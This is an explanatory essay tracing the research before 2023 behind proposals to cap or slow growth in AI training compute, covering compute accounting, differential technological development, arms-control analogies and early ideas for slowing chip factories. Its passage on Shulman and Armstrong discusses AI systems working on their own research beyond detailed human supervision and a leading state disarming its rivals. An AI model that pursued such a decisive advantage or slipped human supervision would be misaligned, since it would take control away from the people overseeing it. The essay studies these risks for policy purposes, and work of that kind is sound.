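# Research before 2023 behind proposals to limit the growth of AI training compute

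## What a limit on AI scaling speed is and which ideas it needed

A limit on AI scaling speed is a rule on how fast developers may increase the computing power used to train their largest AI systems. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explicitly suggested in half a sentence that the most advanced efforts may at some point need to agree on such a limit. Most of the ideas behind the rule are older, and few of the people who developed them had a speed limit in mind. The ideas came from a philosopher writing about nanotechnology and engineered disease, researchers who counted the arithmetic operations in neural networks, people who studied the chip trade, and people thinking about arms control.

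### Training runs and training compute

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the continuous computation that sets those weights, which usually start out more or less random. The computer takes a batch of examples, such as stretches of text with the next word hidden, and calculates the network's guesses. It compares them with the right answers, works out what small change to each weight would have improved the guesses, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a leading run as thousands or millions of such updates, performed on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights that the developer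 can copy and use. Answering one question with a finished model, called inference, takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, compares this count to a distance. Ten million operations is a fixed amount of work, and the time it takes depends on the chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, just as the time needed to travel a distance depends on the vehicle's speed.

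AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that opened the current era of deep learning, shows how training compute is calculated. The figures come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later authors cite as *AI and Compute*. Running one image through the network took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion FLOP. Learning from the image took three times that, because the corrections also have to travel back through the network. The network went through its training set of 1.2 million images 90 times, which brings the total to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model, at under 10²³ FLOP and two orders of magnitude below GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That places GPT-4 around 10²⁵ FLOP, tens of millions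 of times AlexNet's total.

Figures like these normally cover only the final training run. As Heim points out, developers also make trial runs while they adjust a model's design, so the total can be considerably larger.

Developers keep increasing training compute because it brings benefits they can forecast. In many areas of AI, researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how performance on the training task (guessing the next word, for a language model) improves predictably as training compute rises. A few small runs therefore give a fair idea of how well a big one will do at that task. But Shavit noted in 2023 that extrapolations from scaling laws could not yet reliably predict what a bigger model would be able to do in practice.

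In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued from the history of AI that building human knowledge into systems helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computation then overtake it. *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly observes that the latest leading model more often depends on a larger network and stronger computers than on a new concept. Faster chips account for part of the growth in compute, but Amodei and Hernandez thought most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

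### Limiting growth and limiting size

A growth limit restricts how fast the compute used in the largest training runs may rise. Suppose the largest run on the day the rule takes effect used C₀ FLOP, and the rule allows one doubling every T years. The largest run allowed t years later is then C₀ × 2^(t/T) FLOP. If C₀ is 10²⁵ and the rule allows one doubling a year, a run may use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 4 × 10²⁵ after two and 8 × 10²⁵ after three.

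A level cap forbids training runs above a fixed amount of compute, whatever the year. For example, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP but forbids one of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table below compares the largest training run, in FLOP, under each of the two rules and under no rule. It assumes that developers always train the largest run allowed, and that without a rule the largest run would double every six months. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found about that pace for notable systems since 2010 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

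| Years after the start | No rule | Growth limit, one doubling a year | Level cap at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The growth limit slows developers from the start but never stops them, while the cap has no effect for more than three years and then ends growth. Developers under the growth limit pass the level of the cap in the seventh year. A government could also combine the two by limiting the rate of growth and setting a fixed ceiling.

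The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP comes from Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human, which works through an example with that limit on training and a second limit, of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, on running a finished system. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, Aguirre would count the larger model's training towards the small model's total. He would leave out trial models that people have looked at and discarded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise propose to restrict the scale of training, through an international agreement led by the United States and China. Both proposals came after 2022, and both limit the size of training runs rather than how fast they grow.

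A growth limit and a level cap both apply to the number of operations used in training, regardless of what the resulting model can do. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less training compute, which is known as algorithmic progress. Two training runs of equal size some years apart can therefore produce models of quite different ability.

### The six premises

A growth limit rests on six premises, which different people worked out at different times.

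- People can choose when a technology arrives. If every invention came at its own hour whatever anyone decided, a rule about pace would have no effect. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, worked this out under the name of differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.
- Compute drives AI progress. A rule on compute slows AI only so far as AI depends on compute. Joel Hestness and colleagues measured the relationship across several kinds of task in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues did so for language models in 2020.
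- Analysts can measure compute. Someone has to be able to put a figure in FLOP on a training run, and on the runs that came before it. Amodei and Hernandez set out two ways of estimating that figure in their 2018 analysis.
- Governments can control the supply of compute. A developer with unlimited and unrecorded access to chips could ignore the rule. Tim Hwang's 2018 study of how computing power shapes the social effects of machine learning is an early treatment of chips as a point of influence.
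- One party can check that another complies. The general name for this is verification. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described why it would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, and Shavit published a detailed design for monitoring training runs in March 2023.
- Slowing down is worth attempting. Somebody has to think that the delay would do some good and that the effort has a chance. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, could already report that several authors had called for regulation to slow the field, but the question got sustained treatment in a run of essays in 2022, of which Katja Grace's, in December, was the fullest.

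How many of these ideas a growth limit needs depends on who adopts it. A single company that restrains its own training can do so without inspectors or outside control of chips, but rival states would find this harder. Shavit describes parties who would all prefer to test more, or even to give up particularly dangerous models, but cannot tell whether their competitors are being equally careful.

A cap on the level of training compute rests on much the same premises as a limit on its growth, so the same research could support both kinds of proposal. A growth limit takes more information to enforce, because an inspector needs to know the size of the run in question, as with a cap, and also how large the biggest earlier runs were and when they took place. Developers often keep such figures private.

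### What the authors were proposing

Most of the people who developed these premises had goals other than limiting the speed of AI scaling. Bostrom wrote in the same 2002 paper that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because a machine far more intelligent than people could help with other dangers. His examples of technologies to hold back were biological weapons and self-replicating nanomachines. Amodei and Hernandez wanted work on safety and malicious use to start before the trend continued further. A later addendum to their analysis suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research, since some of that research was becoming expensive. Sevilla and colleagues hoped to improve forecasts.

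Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong came closer to addressing pace. They wrote about states racing towards an "intelligence explosion", a point at which AI systems design their own successors and progress accelerates sharply. They thought an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risks, and saw more promise in agreements that would avert an arms race and leave room for careful development. They also imagined going slowly later, once early AI systems had given some powers enough of an advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Their summary gives no permissible rate and does not propose regulating the size of training runs.

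In 2021, Heim treated compute as a point of control. His best guess was that compute could not make a system safe, because developers can only use more or less of it, whereas they can design algorithms and choose data with safety in mind. He still thought that regulating access to compute might lead to better outcomes.

Shavit is the nearest case among the writers on verification. He lists the facts that an inspector could establish about a training run:

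- its total compute;
- what the training data contained;
- how much of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions;
- how the finished model scores on agreed tests.

From these he derives several kinds of rule, including compulsory reporting of large runs, bans or prior approval for the riskiest ones, and safety modifications required of every developer. A growth limit requires, among other things, that inspectors be able to establish a run's total compute. Shavit does not list a growth limit, but he offers the design as a platform for many possible regulations and agreements.

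A few writers between 2009 and 2014 discussed deliberately slowing progress through computer hardware. They were thinking about the chips available to everyone, whereas a limit on the largest training runs is narrower.

### Why the end of 2022 is a useful boundary

Someone who wrote about controlling chips in 2021 cannot have been responding to OpenAI's statement of February 2023, so anything in that earlier work that resembles a growth limit, or that a growth limit would need, has an independent origin. After February 2023, influence could run in both directions, and the people on each side were often in contact or were the same people. For example, the later report on computing power that Heim and colleagues summarise has nineteen authors, several of them OpenAI employees.

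Two of the main papers on verification appeared shortly after the start of 2023, but both draw on older work. Shavit's came out in March, and Mauricio Baker's study of what nuclear arms control can teach the inspectors of AI training followed in April. Part of Shavit's design is a new variant of proof-of-learning, the problem of how a developer can prove that a given training process produced a given model, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues posed in 2021. Neither paper is likely to have begun as a response to a statement that was a few weeks old.

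## Choosing which technologies come first, from 2002

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that humanity give up certain lines of research. He singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of atoms and molecules) because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. He also expected these technologies to be hard to police, because developing them would take only knowledge, while building a nuclear weapon had required scarce materials and closely guarded information.

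Joy first considered a defence suggested by the engineer Eric Drexler, a shield of protective nanomachines that would destroy dangerous ones much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living world, and that nobody could build shields against robots or engineered organisms in time. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic course, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that verification would be difficult, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside ordinary commercial laboratories, and that it would involve some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

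*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply posted on Extropy.org the following month, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Joy's article in 2002 and thanked Joy for discussions. He shared much of Joy's fear of self-replicating machines but thought governments could more easily influence when a technology arrived than prevent it.

### Bostrom's argument in 2002

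Bostrom makes the argument in a few paragraphs in section 9.4 of *Existential Risks*. He starts from the claim that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so some people will evade any ban. The harm they do depends on the technology. A little illegal production of ozone-destroying chemicals does limited harm, but one release of a self-replicating nanomachine could end humanity, so a ban that mostly works is not good enough for the most dangerous technologies.

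Bostrom argues that people can still affect how fast various technologies develop and possibly the order in which they arrive, though how much depends on who "we" are. He therefore proposes the rule of differential technological development, which favours beneficial technologies, especially those that protect against dangerous ones.

Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. He thought a destructive nanomachine would be much easier to build than a defence against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability between the two. This period would run from the year many groups could build the weapon to the year a working defence was in place. A government could shorten it by speeding up the defence, delaying the weapon, or both. Slowing the whole field would not shorten it if both dates moved back equally, so the order of development matters more here than the overall pace.

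If a laboratory got the basic technology before any defence existed, Bostrom wanted states to temporarily restrict the technology's uses and monitor them thoroughly. He thought states should press unwilling countries to join and use force as a last resort. This is the 2002 paper's closest proposal to an enforced slowdown.

For biotechnology, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons and the means of spreading them. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so gain an advantage over potential enemies. That exception is hard to apply between rivals, since each is likely to consider itself responsible.

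Bostrom called a watertight ban exceedingly difficult at least for "technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Elsewhere in the paper he contrasted nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, whose production needs rare isotopes and large, recognisable plants. Joy had drawn the same contrast. It follows that states have a better chance of controlling a technology that needs scarce materials and factories that are easy to spot. Bostrom did not apply this to computers in 2002, but others later applied it to chip factories.

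He wanted superintelligence early because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and because it could speed up nanotechnology so much that the gap between weapon and defence would shrink. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless the safest route was to copy human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make easier. He also recommended pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible, which for a government in 2002 would have meant paying for faster computers.

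In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether such classifications just follow the danger people are discussing most at the time, which was nanotechnology around 2002 and AI twenty years later.

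### AI becomes the technology to delay

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea within AI research in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They called their version differential intellectual progress because it covers philosophy and science as well as technology. They wanted AI safety research to outpace capability research, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman system before anyone could build one that might not be safe. The same field produces both kinds of research, often in the same laboratory, whereas the weapon and the defence in Bostrom's example were separate machines.

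Others extended the idea. The entry *differential progress* in Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, defines the term as improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before making further rapid technological progress. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik hoped that broader philosophical and cosmopolitan thinking would help calm the race for AI and give developers more time to plan.

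Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he addressed the common objection that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it. He observed that scientists rarely raise this objection when a government offers to increase their funding, although it should apply equally then. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his answer, which is to consider how fast technologies develop relative to one another.

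Bostrom accepted much of the reasoning behind the objection. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates this in *Differential Technology Development* with Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. Babbage conceived it in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg grants that the conjecture is strictly false if it covers every possible machine, because there are too many combinations of parts to try, but he reads it as a claim about significant capabilities.

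The conjecture gives no dates, so it allows for long delays and many different orders of arrival. It rules out only avoiding a capability forever while research continues. Sandberg argues that people can often influence the order, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another. He suggests that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages and would then have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

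Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk to judge when superintelligence should arrive. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals, so it grows the longer that condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and going faster does not necessarily reduce it, just as running through a minefield does not make it safer. Superintelligence could end several state risks, which is a reason to want it soon, but its arrival is itself a step risk that more preparation might reduce. Bostrom had stressed the reason for wanting it soon in 2002, but by 2014 he gave far more weight to preparation.

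This led him to ask whether faster computer hardware is desirable. The chapter, which an online reading group discussed under the title *Superintelligence 27*, weighs several effects:

- Faster hardware brings machine intelligence forward and leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- Developers with plenty of computing power can succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building.
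- A large hardware overhang, meaning computing power that has piled up unused by AI, could make the final advance more sudden. People would have less chance to respond, and small, less careful projects would have a better chance of getting there first.
- A sudden advance might also leave one project far enough ahead to prevent a struggle between rivals, which Bostrom counted as a possible benefit.

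On balance, Bostrom thought faster hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects. People alive today might still want it for their own sake. He had already noted in 2002 that about 150,000 people die each day, a loss that matters greatly to anyone who expects advanced technology to extend their lives.

His conclusion about hardware kept the general principle from 2002 but reversed the practical advice. This was also the first time in his work on the subject that he connected the principle to computing power, although he proposed no limit on individual AI projects.

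### The version for science policy

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Its model was climate policy, where governments deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to replace polluting ones. In a summary of the preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues divide the relevant technologies into four kinds. Most of the examples below come from Sandberg, a co-author.

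| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Making dangerous viruses more transmissible |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology to make it less harmful | Capturing carbon at a fossil-fuel power plant |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without altering the risky technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
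| Substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Solar power is also the best evidence that deliberate acceleration can work. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time total shipments double. After ten doublings, a module costs roughly 11 per cent of its original price. Early public support can therefore increase sales, which lowers the price and attracts more buyers. He warns against using the atomic bomb and the Moon landings as models, because each consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

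The claims for the approach became more modest. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* offers it as a principle of responsible innovation. In the revised abstract of December 2023, the co-authors call it one lens for finding policy options, which governments should then assess more broadly. In both versions, its usefulness depends on whether people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing.

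### Whether anyone can sort the safe from the dangerous

Foresight has a poor record. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it, and American engineers used a translation when they designed stealth bombers. Sandberg gives this example as evidence against his own position, but he still thinks prediction is feasible where the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, where improvement is gradual, or where the technology spreads slowly enough for people to learn from early use. For example, physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones.

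Nielsen thinks prediction is not the only difficulty, since people disagree about whether even familiar technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces could help people keep up with AI, or they could give companies and governments influence over people's thoughts. An army can even use vaccines offensively, by protecting its own side before it spreads a disease. When Nielsen discussed such cases with well-informed people, many told him the answer was obvious, but their answers contradicted each other.

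Research on AI safety has the same problem. Nielsen and many others argue that some of it has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents, but it may also make the model more useful and so bring in money to develop the next model. To apply Muehlhauser and Salamon's rule, someone has to judge whether the gain in safety is larger than the speedup.

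One reply is to improve how technologies are judged. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different views. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Drawing such a map would require the foresight that critics doubt. Sandberg concedes, more usefully, that the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on a known danger, and less well for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects. Quantum-safe encryption meets his condition because engineers know which codes a quantum computer would break, but computing power does not, because the same chips are used for safety research, medicine and weapons design.

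A limit on the size or growth of training runs avoids part of this problem, because an inspector does not have to decide whether a line of research is dangerous. But it also delays the benefits of large models along with the harms. If safety researchers need those models for their work, it may delay some of the protection too.

### Whether governments can delay a technology

Sandberg's survey of past bans gives a more mixed picture than Bostrom's opening claim. American controls on the export of encryption software in the 1990s largely failed because code was so easy to copy. Decades of drug prohibition restricted scientific research on drugs more than drug use. But in 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle, and controls on materials and equipment have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Bans on human cloning have also held,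 though Sandberg attributes this to low demand.

He concludes that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. The largest AI training runs need the kind of infrastructure he describes, but strong demand and the number of interested companies and states make them harder to control.

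Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly, since a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Opponents of nuclear power did not stop the industry, but they plausibly made some types of reactor so expensive to develop that companies gave them up. The lock is a fair comparison for a growth limit only if a single violation would not be catastrophic. Bostrom's argument about self-replicating machines applies in full if one illegal training run could produce an uncontrollable system.

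### The case for speed

Delaying AI would also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer if AI would protect them from those dangers. Nick Beckstead quantified this trade-off for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making effort that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An earlier GiveWell post, *Empowerment and catastrophic risk*, explains GiveWell's view that faster general development improves humanity's prospects. Beckstead's analysis, published by GiveWell as *Differential technological development* (2015), uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI, leaving 14 for all other causes.

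Beckstead spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible once it arrived. Under these assumptions, developing AI one year sooner removes 14/85, or about 0.16 points, of other risk. This is cancelled out if developing it sooner also raises the risk from AI by 0.16 points, which is 3.3 per cent of the original 5. In general, if r is the risk from AI divided by all other risks, a speed-up of X years breaks even when it increases the risk from AI by a fraction X/(85r).

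The model does not specify how much haste would increase the risk. As an illustration, Beckstead supposed that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5. Losing a year of preparation would then add 0.125 points of risk, less than the 0.16 points that speed would remove, so speed would be slightly safer.

Modestly different estimates would reverse this result. In the illustration, each lost year adds 2.5 per cent to the risk from AI. At that rate, speed stops being worthwhile once r exceeds about 0.47, and r is 0.36 on the survey's figures. With the other risks held at 14 points, delay is therefore better if the risk from AI is above roughly 6.6 per cent. In a comment on the post, Brian Tomasik put r close to 10. At that value, a year's speed-up is not worthwhile if it raises the risk from AI by more than 0.12 per cent. Beckstead called the net effect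 of faster progress unclear and had little confidence in the survey's estimates.

He also listed reasons to doubt the model's structure. Other dangers will not be spread evenly over the century. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 anyway and dangerous nanotechnology only in 2060, getting AI earlier would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology. AI might not remove the danger of nuclear war at all. Safety research might be more productive when AI is further along, so a year of delay could be worth much more or much less than the average. The model also leaves out who develops AI first and how much hardware will be available when it arrives. These doubts weaken a confident case for either delay or speed, but the calculation shows what the two sides must disagree about: the size of the other risks, AI's power to reduce them, and the value of an extra year of preparation.

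### Recent uses and the missing quantity

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the principle its best-known recent form in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted to speed up the development of secure software, protection against epidemics and tools that help people judge information, preferably without putting a central authority in charge. Bostrom had recommended surveillance as a protective technology in 2002, provided that citizens could also monitor those carrying it out. Nielsen, by contrast, expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

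In January 2025 Buterin added a more forceful option in *d/acc: one year later*. If legal liability for AI developers proved insufficient, he would favour having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Large-scale AI chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. The proposal would temporarily reduce all large-scale computing, whereas a growth limit would restrain only the largest training runs. But it specifies an amount and a means of enforcement for the slowing half of the principle.

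Bostrom's 2002 version said that vaccines should come before biological weapons, but it did not specify how much to slow a dangerous technology, how to measure the slowing, or what starting point to use. Funders don't need such figures to choose between projects, and Katja Grace could still use the principle in December 2022 to argue for slowing AI. But a regulator who wants to limit the speed of AI needs a quantity that inspectors can measure and compare from year to year. Muehlhauser and Salamon's "capability" did not meet that need in 2012 because there was no agreed scale for it. Bostrom's discussion of hardware came closer, since engineers could count chips and operations, but he did not turn it into a rule.

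## Early proposals to slow computer hardware, 2009 to 2014

Before Bostrom's book came out in 2014, a few writers had asked whether governments could slow AI down, and two of them had identified computer chips as the place to do it. They expected human-level AI to come either from programmers designing it from scratch or from whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer.

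### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Critics of the calls for regulation that Shulman reported in 2009 had argued that competition between countries would make regulation fail, much as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Shulman asked whether the nuclear comparison holds for software as capable as a skilled person.

Shulman and Armstrong took the comparison further in 2011. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones could still deter the earlier ones. A state with a short lead in AI might gain a much larger advantage, because it could set its AI systems to work on research. A rival that trailed by only months might then be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely even if the rival had nuclear weapons.

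AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the danger of developing it. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire, but their rough calculations made this look extremely improbable. We therefore have little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a larger risk of catastrophe. In an AI race, everyone bears the risk of an accident, while the winner gets most of the benefit. Extra computing power increases the temptation to take that risk, because running AI systems faster or in more copies speeds up research. But people can then no longer supervise the systems in detail.

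Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. One obstacle is that each advance in AI brings economic and humanitarian benefits, some of which governments would have to give up because of a distant and unfamiliar danger.

Verification is another obstacle. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and recognisable plants that reveal a nuclear programme, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every member state. They would also have to catch violations early, because a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion, unlike one that secretly built a bomb, might be strong enough to ignore other states' attempts to punish it.

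Most other proposals of the time would have regulated research. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, collected several, including review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities. Wilson made the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research was worrying enough for states to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such regulation was unlikely in the near future because most academics did not consider the danger serious. These plans also have the problem Shulman and Armstrong described, because dangerous research could take place wherever there are programmers and computers.

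### Berglas's ban on faster chips

Anthony Berglas avoided that problem by proposing to restrict computer makers instead of users. In a paper he revised between 2009 and 2012, he called for "a moratorium on producing faster computers". He argued that a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world might take the last step to AI, and that nobody could stop knowledge from reaching them. Making faster chips, however, requires large investments, very pure silicon, precise machinery and big teams with many specialities. As a precedent, he cited government control of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, since making a bomb is relatively easy for someone who already has either material.

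Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent human-level AI, according to a communication that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite. His proposal still belongs at the start of this line of work because it contains the main idea of later chip controls, which is that producing chips is harder to hide than using them.

### Gwern's argument about chip factories

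A pseudonymous essayist known as Gwern made the same argument at much greater length in 2012, before coming across Berglas's version. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that brain emulation needs enormous computing power, which will exist only if Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the long trend of fitting more transistors onto each chip, which makes computing cheaper. The essay argues that this trend needs ever more advanced chip factories, which are few, expensive and within reach of governments, so regulating them globally could delay brain emulation.

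Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP per second, depending on how much of the brain's detail the simulation copies. If the trend at the time continued, supercomputers would reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher by 2111. AI designed from scratch might need much less computing power, if programmers found efficient methods. Slower hardware would therefore make designed AI more likely to arrive before emulation. Gwern noted that people often regarded emulations as untrustworthy and dangerous.

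Slowing hardware would make chips more expensive, hurt poor countries, and cause deaths by slowing economic growth. He said he could not make the case for accepting these harms and would examine only whether the plan could work.

Gwern associated designed AI with mathematical insight and emulation with raw computing power, but the leading designed systems have turned out to need vast amounts of computation too. A slowdown in chips today would therefore hold back the kind of AI he expected it to favour.

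Gwern next argued that people could slow Moore's law. He said it had held for more than 60 years because nobody had seriously tried to stop it and governments had subsidised chip research throughout. He pointed to older technologies that states had given up or suppressed, such as Ming China's great sea voyages and firearms in Tokugawa Japan.

Gwern reports that a leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion by 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was spending more than $9.3 billion on one in 2012 and planning another at over $26 billion, about the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Gwern quotes a rule of thumb that the cost doubles every three years, but his own figures imply a slower rise, with a doubling about every seven years between 1998 and 2010, or every five if TSMC's 2012 factory is included. He also quotes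 an industry consultancy that saw no increase between the late 1990s and 2003, because factories were getting more output from the same investment.

Rising costs had already driven companies out of chip manufacturing. Fewer than 14 firms made most of the world's chips. Twenty companies could manufacture at 130 nanometres, an old generation of chip technology, but only five could do so at 20 to 22 nanometres, the newest generation in 2012.

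Gwern thought economics ruled out the possibility that regulation would push chip production into many small factories. Chip makers cut costs and improve their chips by producing in huge volumes, so small factories would make expensive chips and improve them slowly, which is what the regulator wanted.

Secret chip factories would also be hard to run. An advanced plant can use 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and tens of miles of pipes for purified water. Illegal drug laboratories, by contrast, survive because they are small and their recipes are often a century old. In 2012, all the leading chip factories were in the United States or allied countries.

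Gwern argued that terrorists could not achieve lasting control of the industry. He was almost certain that no state would attack a chip factory to delay AI, because the United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, when the danger was far clearer. He concluded that government regulation was the remaining option.

He collected examples of accidents to show that progress in hardware is fragile. In December 2010 a Toshiba memory-chip plant lost power for 0.07 seconds, and the company expected to lose up to 20 per cent of its shipments over about two months. An analyst calculated that this loss would equal 7.5 per cent of the world's supply, but expected no effect over the year as a whole.

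The 2011 floods in Thailand are a better case. They hit an area with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity, and prices rose sharply. A reader of the essay objected that research had continued, so prices should return to their old trend once the factories reopened. Gwern kept checking, and by August 2014 the old trend had not returned. A dollar then bought 33 gigabytes, but it would have bought 79 if prices had resumed halving every year from their raised level. The floods may not have been the cause, since mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers over the same period, and firms with few competitors have less reason to cut prices.

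### Whether states would agree

Readers objected more to the scheme's politics than to its engineering. One pointed out that states had failed to coordinate on carbon emissions. This reader argued that if some countries banned better chips, others would see a chance to get ahead, smugglers would supply everyone else, and China could continue alone. The same reader thought the nuclear comparison was misleading, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Those five benefited from the treaty and had the power to enforce it, whereas a halt to Moore's law would immediately hurt every country that signed, including those that only buy chips.

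Gwern replied that people had expected nuclear weapons to spread everywhere and had been wrong. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1964. Gwern counted eight in 2012. He also thought that a country would find it harder to continue Moore's law alone than to build a bomb. States that acquired nuclear weapons late generally made crude ones, far behind the American and Soviet designs. A country that wanted to continue Moore's law would have to reach the most advanced technology and then surpass it every couple of years, without the foreign suppliers that every chip maker relies on. He asked how many decades China would need to do this.

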